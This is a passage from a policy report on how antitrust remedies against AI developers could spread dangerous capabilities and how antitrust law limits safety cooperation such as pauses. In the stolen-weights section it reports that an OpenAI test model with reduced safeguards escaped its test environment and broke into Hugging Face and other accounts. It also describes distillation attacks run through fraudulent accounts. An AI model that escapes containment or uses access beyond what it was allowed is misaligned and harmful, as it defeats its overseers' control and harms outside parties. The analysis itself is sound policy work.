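| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Downloadable models probably trail the best closed models by more on private benchmarks than on public ones, because developers can tune a model to do well on tests they can see. Even so, most estimates put the lag at around half a year. An order to release a year-old model would therefore add little to what anyone can already download, while an order to release the newest one could make its capabilities available several months sooner.

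An average lag may not hold for an unusually large advance. AISI cautions that its results do not show whether open models will match the jump in hacking ability made in April 2026 by two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But predictions of a long lead have also held up poorly. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that ten weeks later the Chinese developer Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks, though general benchmarks don't show whether it matched them in hacking.

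Open models also tend to come with weaker safeguards. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. CAISI found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop working attacks, and that it refused fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models it was compared with. In CAISI's full assessment, it was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models.

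### Distillation and the developers' response

Some of this catching up relies on distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Many legitimate business customers would exceed the average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, so a developer has to recognise the pattern across accounts rather than look for a few very large customers.

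It is unclear how much capability the three companies gained. Epoch AI thinks distillation can cut the computing needed for a given level of ability severalfold, but probably not tenfold. It cites a distillation of DeepSeek-R1 that needed only about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) of output, and estimates that MiniMax may have taken 100 billion from Claude. But distilled models often do worse outside the tests they were tuned for, and a developer that wants a strong reasoning model still has to run its own large-scale training by trial and error.

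Developers have since made distillation harder. In October, Anthropic stopped letting customers edit a conversation's history, which had been one way to extract the model's reasoning (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Tighter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic are among the causes of delay to Z.ai's next major model, GLM-5.5, according to *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026).

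The delays suggest that distillation had been useful, but new US limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres came in the same month, and the reports don't separate the two effects. The blocks haven't ended distillation. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported in November that Chinese use of it was broadening and could undercut the US restrictions on chips.

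### Stolen weights and departing staff

No theft of a leading closed model's weights seems to have been made public, though a developer might not notice or announce one. Less closely guarded weights have leaked. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted the weights publicly about a week later. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Both leaks came after the developer had given copies to outsiders, which a forced licence would require.

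In a 2024 study, RAND researchers described 38 ways to steal model weights and thought that developers would need years of work to resist theft by the most capable governments. In July 2026 a model in an internal OpenAI test, with its safeguards deliberately reduced, escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ramzanali told the Senate that it had also breached at least four other outside accounts. A company that received a frontier model under a court order would have to keep it from escaping as well as protect it from theft, probably with less experience than OpenAI.

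Staff carry know-how when they change companies, and California law generally prevents employers from stopping these moves. Epoch AI observes that researchers move in both directions between developers with a lot of computing power and those with little, which limits how much either side gains. Some employees also steal trade secrets. In January 2026 a US jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to benefit Chinese companies.

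The most important departure was probably that of the OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic in 2021. As far as anyone knows, they took no weights with them, and within a few years Anthropic was one of the leading developers. Experienced staff with enough money can therefore create a new frontier developer without a court order, but it takes time.

### How much access raises real danger

The faster spread of AI capability is harmful only if people use it to do things they otherwise couldn't. The evidence that they do is stronger for hacking than for biology.

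An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview, including about fifteen benchmarks. The model was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend at writing exploits, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. Its advantage at finding flaws was less clear. After 21 organisations got the model, their disclosures of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but they had also started spending far more on the search. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

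Weaker models can be dangerous too. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and a cheap model now lets many more people exploit it before everyone has updated.

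These experiments measure what a model can do when nobody is defending against it. AISI's simulated networks, for example, had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Attacking a well-run bank would be harder, but many organisations are less careful than a bank.

Biology also involves physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic material. Four of 77 people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five of 76 in the internet-only group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance.

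This trial is the best direct evidence available, and it is reassuring about novices using the models of mid-2025, but it can't rule out that AI helped them. Few people in either group succeeded, and the AI group would have needed about 13 completions for a statistically significant difference, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. It also did not test trained biologists, who may need help with different steps, and models have improved a great deal since then.

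For now, hacking is the main reason to be cautious about remedies. Someone can use a stolen or licensed model to attack computers as soon as it is running, whereas someone who wants to poison people still needs materials, equipment and skill.

### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview is a useful test case for a non-discrimination duty, because the company sold the model to some customers and refused others on safety grounds. It announced the model in April 2026 as part of a programme to secure important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, eleven outside launch partners and more than 40 other organisations got access. They paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, after using up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic.

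In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Each new member had to meet security requirements and maintain software whose failure could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

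The lawyer Madhavi Singh thinks the arrangement could favour large companies. She points out that Google could secure its browser while smaller competitors had to wait, and that CrowdStrike got the model while smaller security firms did not. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were also missing from the launch, and she finds it unclear how Anthropic chose. Four of the eleven launch partners (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) had invested in Anthropic. The investments don't prove favouritism, because these companies also run much of the world's computing, but a regulator would want to ask about them.

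The neutrality rule that Ramzanali and Rajan drafted would probably not have forbidden the restriction as a whole. The rule covers which versions of a model customers can use, but it protects only similarly situated customers, and a company that maintains an operating system for a billion people is not similarly situated to an anonymous buyer. But it could have affected individual choices within the programme. A small security firm with good safeguards might be similarly situated to CrowdStrike, and the free credits would count as a discount, which the draft also covers.

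An access duty would have been more of a problem if it had required developers to offer every model they sell to every paying customer. Anthropic would then have had to either release Mythos Preview generally or sell it to nobody. If it had sold it to nobody, the partners would not have found those flaws with it.

To tell a safety restriction from favouritism, a regulator could ask for the following:

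- a specific danger that an outside body such as AISI or CAISI has tested
- published admission criteria, which apply equally to the developer's investors and its competitors
- a limit on use, so that partners can repair software with the model but can't use it to improve unrelated products
- a quick appeal to an outside decision-maker with its own technical staff
- an expiry date, after which the developer has to justify the restriction again

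The expiry date matters because the reason for secrecy weakens over time. Anthropic itself expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months. After that, a restriction mostly protects the developer's chosen partners. A review every three months would be reasonable at the current pace.

The developer's own use of a model is harder to deal with. A company that withholds a model from customers may still use it to write code for products that compete with those customers' products. A regulator could limit internal use to safety work, but this would be difficult to monitor, and the company would argue that it can supervise its own staff more easily than it can supervise outside users.

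Restricting access also harms safety. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need the most advanced tools to defend themselves. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice* reports that Anthropic let its partners share findings with other companies, regulators and the public. This reduced the harm somewhat, because other defenders can learn about a flaw without getting the model. Sharing findings may be the least risky way to help companies outside the programme, although they still can't use the model to search their own code.

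### A neutrality rule for API access

A neutrality rule would require developers to provide only a service. Most businesses can already buy API access to the leading models, so the rule would mainly help those that a developer turns away for commercial reasons, as happened to the coding start-up Windsurf. Ramzanali and Rajan note that in January 2026 Anthropic reportedly stopped xAI from using Claude through Cursor, an independent coding tool. Requiring Anthropic to serve xAI would raise a greater safety concern, because xAI builds its own models and the duty could open a legal route to distillation.

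The added risk should still be small if the rule lets developers forbid customers to train competing models and monitor whether they comply. The Google search order contains similar protection against artificial queries. The rule would also need to let developers keep customer records for a while. Anthropic kept Fable 5 usage data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, and some customers objected. A neutrality rule should not let customers demand an exemption from such retention because other products keep data for less time.

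The best argument against this optimistic view is that the threat of lawsuits could let misuse last longer. Anthropic found about 24,000 accounts that it considered fraudulent. If each account holder could sue for unfair exclusion, the company might hesitate to close accounts on incomplete evidence. Congress could reduce this problem by letting developers suspend an account first and defend the decision afterwards, with no damages if they acted in good faith.

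Ramzanali has asked Congress for both a non-discrimination duty and mandatory government testing before release. The two would work well together because the testing agency would already have evidence about a model's dangers when a customer challenged a refusal of access. He also argues that testing should not lead to a ban on open-weight models, which limits how much his plan would slow the spread of dangerous capabilities.

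A neutrality rule could help defenders. A small security firm that competes with a developer's own security product would have a better chance of getting the same model on the same terms.

### Separating cloud or chips from models

Splitting Google's cloud or chip business from its model developers would affect the spread of AI capability through access to computing power. An independent cloud company would have no model of its own to protect, so it might sell more computing power to developers that are trying to catch up. The split would not give anyone new model weights or know-how.

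Limited computing power does seem to constrain Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to stretch from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. But the large cloud companies already sell to their competitors, as Google does to Anthropic, so separation may change little. It could slow the spread of AI capability if the cloud and chip companies had to sell their stakes in developers.

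Export controls would be the main safeguard, because they apply no matter who owns the data centre. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a US rule from November that restricts chip sales to outside data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. The government could also require cloud companies to check who their large customers are.

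Google could reply that an integrated company can protect its model weights better because it designs the chips, data centres and model together. This is plausible, and separation would put Google's weights on another company's machines. But Anthropic and OpenAI already rely on other companies' machines, so a court would want evidence that their weights are less secure than Google's before relying heavily on this argument. The benefit of separation is that customers would depend less on a few companies that control every stage of production.

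### Sharing data with competitors

How much a data-sharing order spreads dangerous capability depends almost entirely on whether the data include a model's answers. Sharing records of search queries and clicks adds very little to proliferation, because they don't contain instructions for breaking into a computer. These records can expose people's private lives, but privacy techniques and audits can deal with most of that risk.

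Records of conversations with a frontier model are different, because they can be used directly for distillation. The companies that Anthropic accused had to create thousands of false accounts to collect such records, and an order like this would give them to those companies' American counterparts in bulk. If the records included the model's hidden reasoning, the order would also undo the protections that Anthropic added in October.

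A court could reduce this danger by ordering the developer to share only users' questions and ratings, after removing personal details and dangerous topics. Competitors would rightly object that this leaves them with the least useful part, but the questions would still help them learn what customers want, and they could write their own answers. Letting users take their own conversations to another service carries much less risk, since each person holds only a tiny fraction of the total.

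### Splitting a developer

If a court splits an AI developer into two competitors, both may want the same weights, whereas the successors to a telephone company each get different wires. The easiest solution is to give each competitor a copy of the weights, which would increase the number of frontier holders from three to four and raise the earlier illustrative risk of a leak from 14% to about 19% a year. The two successors would also start level with each other, which is especially dangerous in the race models.

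Dividing the staff could be as harmful as the copying. A developer may have only a few people who know how to protect its weights or test a model for biological risks, and each successor company would need such a group from its first day. Competitors can already try to hire these people, but they would probably have a better chance of succeeding during the confusion of a breakup.

A court could avoid much of this by giving each model to only one successor and letting the other buy API access for a few years. It could also require both companies to have an approved safety and security team before the split takes effect, much as Britain's nuclear inspectors required plans before large staff cuts. Separating a developer's consumer products from its models would be safer still, because the weights would stay where they are and the new product company would become an API customer.

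The strongest argument for a split is about concentrated power more than prices. A single company with a much more capable model than anyone else's could gain enormous economic and political power, and outsiders would have few ways to resist if it misused that power. If it were split in two, the resulting companies could check each other. With three developers at the frontier, the argument is not very pressing now, but it would become much stronger if one of them pulled far ahead. However, that lead might also give the developer time for safety work, which a split would take away, so a court would have to decide which danger was greater.

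A split could make customers less dependent on one system if the successors built different models. For the first year or so, both would probably run the same model, with the same flaws.

### Licensing weights

Forced licensing of a current frontier model would add the most risk. Every licensee would hold a complete copy that it could alter, and one careless employee could make that copy permanently public. The Meta and Mistral leaks suggest that contracts don't reliably prevent this kind of release. Licensees could also remove safeguards for legitimate reasons, such as studying attacks, and then lose control of the unprotected version.

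Supporters of licensing can point out that open-weight models will probably catch up within half a year anyway, and that access to weights has real benefits. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the attack in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions of others. A company with its own copy of a model is also safe from a sudden loss of service like the one on 12 June. Outside researchers can study weights in ways that an API doesn't allow.

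These are good reasons to value open models, but they don't require a licence to the newest one. A half-year delay is long enough to repair many of the flaws a new model can find. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, notes that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. The delay is more useful when the new capability is more unusual.

The most effective safeguard would be to license only models that are no more capable than those already freely available. The order would then add almost nothing to proliferation, though it wouldn't help competition much either. Alternatively, licensees could adapt a model and run it inside a secure data centre without being able to copy it out. This is closer to API access than to a true licence, but it would give competitors most of the commercial benefit.

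Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, suggest a third option. They want developers to publish a small "analog" of each frontier model, with 0.5% to 5% of its parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), one to three months after the original's release. Researchers could use the analog to develop safety methods that also work on the original. They estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost about $93,000 to make and host, and describe experiments in which a method for suppressing hidden harmful behaviour carried over from a smaller model to larger ones.

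The proposal assumes that such a small model would not be very dangerous, which is doubtful near the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters. One of its distilled versions has 32 billion, or just under 5%, and Epoch AI's figures show how much ability it kept:

| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | Distilled version |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 72.6% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 97.3% | 94.3% |
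| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 62.1% |

The distilled version may have lost more on other tasks, and hacking ability may not shrink in the same way as mathematical ability. But an analog released after one month could reach the public well before an open-weight competitor. A lower size limit would help, as would requiring the analog to pass a test for dangerous abilities before release. Upadhyay and colleagues propose a security evaluation, but they leave it to the developer, which would have a commercial reason to fail its own analog.

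### Comparing the remedies

The risk ratings below are judgements about how much each remedy would spread the capabilities of a late-2026 frontier model beyond the spread that would happen anyway.

| Remedy | How capability could spread | Added risk | Best safeguard | Main safety benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent licensing | Permission to use published ideas | Very small | None needed | Little |
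| Disclosure of training methods | Competitors avoid failed experiments | Small to moderate, largest for companies with ample computing | Delay, and no disclosure of dangerous findings | More outside scrutiny |
| Neutrality rule with a security exception | Distillation, slower removal of abusers | Small | Right to suspend first, with quick outside review | More defenders get access |
| Duty to sell every model to everyone | Misuse of the most dangerous models | Moderate to large | Staged release to vetted customers | Widest access for defenders |
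| Separating cloud or chips from models | More computing for followers | Small, direction uncertain | Export controls and customer checks | Less dependence on integrated companies |
| Sharing search data | Almost none | Very small | Privacy techniques and audits | More alternatives to one search engine |
| Sharing conversations with a model | Distillation in bulk | Moderate | Leave out the model's answers | Little |
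| Separating products from models | One more API customer | Small | Security terms in the supply contract | Less concentrated power |
| Splitting a developer into two competitors | Second copy of the weights, divided safety staff | Moderate to large | One holder for each model, approved safety teams | Less concentrated power, and eventually more varied systems |
| Publishing small analog models | Some frontier ability in a downloadable form | Small to moderate, depending on size | Independent testing and a lower size limit | Safety research by outsiders |
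| Licensing older weights | Copies of a model that open ones already match | Very small | Independent check that the match is real | Some protection against loss of service |
| Licensing current weights | Permanent copies at every licensee | Large | Use only inside a secure data centre | More defenders, less dependence on one company |

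## Antitrust law and agreements between developers on safety

A company can decide on its own to delay a dangerous model, and antitrust law rarely prevents it. If a court had split that company in two, the same delay would require an agreement between competitors. Remedies that create more independent developers therefore make restraint harder to arrange, because more companies have to consent and antitrust law limits what they may agree on.

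If each developer has an 80% chance of accepting a proposed pause, independently of the others, the chance that all of them accept is 51% with three developers, 33% with five and 17% with eight. Developers that face the same public pressure would tend to accept or refuse together, so the chance of unanimous acceptance probably falls less steeply than this as their number grows. A pause might also do some good even if some developers refused, though the race models suggest that a single refusal by a developer near the front would push the others to resume.

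US officials have mostly welcomed the number of developers. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". It covers agreements between separate firms of any size, whereas section 2 deals with monopolists. Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts read section 1 as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints. A few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices, dividing up customers or restricting output, are illegal per se, which means that courts don't examine their effects or consider justifications. Courts judge most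 other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

If oil refiners agree to produce less, customers pay more for oil. AI developers that agreed to slow down could still sell just as many subscriptions at the same price, but each customer would get a worse model than competition would have produced. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks a court could readily treat a coordinated pause as a restriction of output, although it may also be the most useful safety measure available. The developers could argue for the rule of reason, which courts sometimes apply even to output restrictions when they have little experience with that kind of arrangement. No court has yet judged an agreement to pause AI development.

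Good motives would not help the developers much. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that a defendant may argue that an agreement improves competition, but not that competition itself is dangerous. Developers could therefore defend a joint testing standard by arguing that it gives customers a product they can trust, but they would have more trouble defending a pause by arguing that racing each other is unsafe.

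The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue under section 1. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and they bring most antitrust cases. So even if the government promised not to sue over a safety agreement, the developers' customers still could.

### The pacing statements of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the AI industry to slow down. He warned that in as little as six months AI agents might be able to shut down the internet. He wanted the US government to mediate talks between developers, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (which makes the Grok models) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly responded favourably that day, according to the Associated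 Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that its work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, reacted on 15 September by saying that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the regulations would keep out challengers. He did not name Anthropic, and he said he was giving his personal opinion.

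### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduces the value of a subscription. They want triple damages and an injunction.

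Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. It relies on press reports and executives' public statements, and the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. They also use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. This inference is weak because a company may ask for permission simply out of caution, and holding the request against it would discourage others from asking.

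The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They do not need to, because after *Professional Engineers* they can win without proving bad faith. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Such an objection would have had little chance, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims since 1961.

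The plaintiffs' main difficulty will be proving an agreement. Executives can share an opinion about the pace of AI without promising each other anything, and in *Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that plausibly suggest an actual agreement. Lehane's remark helps the plaintiffs more than the essay does because it confirms private contact, but the companies may have been working on tests rather than on pace. The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something, and nobody can observe how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement.

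No ruling in Buist appears to have been reported by early December 2026. Subscribers' antitrust claims can fail early. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed one such claim over OpenAI's exclusive use of Microsoft's cloud. But that case was about a supplier's terms, and courts are stricter with deals between competitors, like the one alleged in Buist.

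### The administration's response and OpenAI's proposal

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". By early October the developers had approached Congress and federal regulators, and the administration had dismissed their request as "moat-digging", an attempt to protect their position from new competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. In his essay, Amodei had asked for a much narrower waiver for safety conversations, which would let developers discuss a slowdown but not carry one out.

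On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the metric. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

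The proposal carries more antitrust risk than a promise to test carefully, because it would cap the quality of what each company sells. A cap that any developer can exceed by meeting a published standard is easier to defend than a fixed cap. Much would also depend on who judges the safeguards, because competitors in that role could hold back a rival for commercial reasons. Kaplan's objection to the yardstick also matters legally, because a court is unlikely to trust a standard that a developer can meet by gaming the measurement. The Buist plaintiffs could try to add both statements to their complaint as further evidence of an agreement made in public.

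### Which forms of cooperation are low-risk

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, goes through the ways in which developers might cooperate and considers how each would fare under section 1. His conclusions are roughly these:

| Form of cooperation | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Testing each other's models, or designing tests together | Low |
| Telling each other about safety incidents and near misses | Low |
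| Sharing safety methods | Low, if they leave out pricing plans and release dates |
| One developer pausing on its own | Very low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing because a law requires it | None |
| Pausing when a shared auditor reports that any developer's model has failed a test | Uncertain |
| A contract between developers to pause | High |
| Agreeing on minimum prices to pay for safety work | Very high |
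| Agreeing that one developer will serve businesses and another consumers | Very high |

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the four kinds of pause in 2023. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it. The other developers are told of the failure and pause work on similar models until adequate precautions are in place. If the developers sign a contract with each other to do this, they directly restrict each other's output. With a shared auditor, each developer signs only with the auditor, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would give the developers a respectable argument for the rule of reason. That argument may fail, because courts can treat separate contracts with one intermediary as a single agreement if each company knew the others were joining.

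Even low-risk cooperation gets harder when it involves unreleased models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models, but only on those already public. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may explain this limit, though commercial secrecy would explain it equally well. A competitor with access to an unreleased model learns what is coming and perhaps when. An outside tester could avoid this problem by running the tests and sharing only the safety results.

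An older promise in OpenAI's charter could raise antitrust problems. If another project that shares OpenAI's values and cares about safety comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting the project would presumably require the other developer's consent, which would make it an agreement. The charter is too vague to count as an agreement yet.

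### Existing protections and their gaps

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research by requiring courts to judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the Justice Department and the FTC can also limit any damages to the actual loss. The Act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, so it would probably protect most joint safety testing. It doesn't cover an agreement to pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products. Felstead suggests amending it to allow restrictions that respond to a specific danger, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

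The agencies could also say in advance what they will tolerate. In their 2000 guidelines, they promised not to challenge most collaborations between firms with a combined market share of 20% or less, or research collaborations that faced at least three independent rivals. A collaboration among all the leading AI developers would have failed both tests. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so he would not necessarily oppose new guidance, even though he is suspicious of an exemption.

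Developers can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to sue over a specific plan. This would suit an incident-sharing scheme well, because the developers could describe exactly what they would exchange. But neither a letter nor guidelines prevent private plaintiffs from suing, and a new administration can change the department's position.

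Only a statute would reliably stop suits like Buist. Congress passed one for a similar purpose in 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats for defensive purposes without violating antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute's draft Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act follows the same pattern and would protect the exchange of information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce a risk from a frontier model. The agencies could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct, but developers would keep their protection from damages suits unless Congress withdrew it.

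People disagree about how much the developers need such a statute. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing law leaves them more room for joint safety work than many in the debate assume (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). He is probably right about testing and incident reports, but the law still has a gap, which mostly concerns agreements on the pace of development.

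### Would a waiver entrench the leading developers?

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Many antitrust specialists also oppose an exemption, though less harshly. Most of the experts surveyed in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, rejected a special exemption and welcomed guidance from the agencies. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. AT&T's ban on other companies' telephone equipment and the engineers' ban on bidding both fit that history.

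Critics are right that an antitrust exemption for agreements on the pace of development could be very profitable for developers. If they no longer had to outdo each other, they could spend less on training and still keep their customers. Such an agreement might also preserve the current ranking of developers, which would benefit the leader.

But a slowdown that binds only the leaders leaves everyone else free to catch up, and open-weight developers are only about half a year behind. The leaders' position would be secure only if something also held back newcomers. Expensive licensing rules could do that, so Ferguson's objection to combining regulation with an exemption is stronger than an objection to the exemption alone. The leaders' short lead also weakens the case for a voluntary slowdown, which would gain little time if outsiders ignored it.

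A narrow waiver could avoid these effects. It could cover discussions of dangerous capabilities, incidents and safeguards, and leave agreements on prices, customers and release dates subject to antitrust law. Congress could set an expiry date for the waiver and require the developers to admit any qualified newcomer, keep records for the agencies and publish their decisions. Without a waiver, regulators could still get some of the benefit by requiring incident reports and circulating them, as the FCC did with telephone outages.

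The supervision has to be real, which is currently a weak point. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) reports that Gail Slater, the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, left in February 2026 after less than a year. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took direct control of the division in late June without a formal announcement, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. One expert in the Chamber's survey favoured a business review letter but wished for more confidence in today's agencies.

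### Could a consent decree order safety cooperation?

A consent decree could probably require some cooperation, because the parties to a settlement can agree to terms that a judge could not impose after a trial. The terms must still fall within the general scope of the case and serve the purpose of the law the case is based on. A decree that split an AI developer in two could meet that test by requiring the successors to warn each other about thefts and about flaws in models they had both inherited. The 1982 decree that broke up the Bell System similarly required a single point of contact for emergencies. Such terms would be harder to justify in a case about default search contracts, for example.

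Music licensing shows that competitors can cooperate under a decree for a long time. ASCAP, an American society of composers and publishers, licenses its members' songs together for a single fee. It has operated under a consent decree since 1941, and a federal judge can set the fee if ASCAP and a customer disagree. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), the Supreme Court said that a decree does not protect a company against claims by outsiders, even for conduct that the decree contemplates. But it refused to condemn the joint licence as illegal per se, and it told the lower court to take the decree into account. AI developers cooperating under a decree could likewise expect a court to consider it, but they would not be immune.

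The oversight would need to include at least:

- an independent technical committee, like those in the Microsoft and Google orders, with access to everything the developers exchange
- a ban on discussing prices, customers and release dates
- an outside body, such as the government's testing centre CAISI, to decide whether a model has failed a test
- regular reviews, at which the judge can replace tests that have become obsolete

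Such a decree could safely cover joint testing and incident reports. It would be a poor way to order pauses because it binds only the companies in the case. If a decree required Google to pause, Anthropic and OpenAI could carry on, and any promise they made to join in would be an ordinary agreement under section 1. A statute requiring a pause would bind every developer in the country, including any created by a breakup, and the pause would not count as an agreement.
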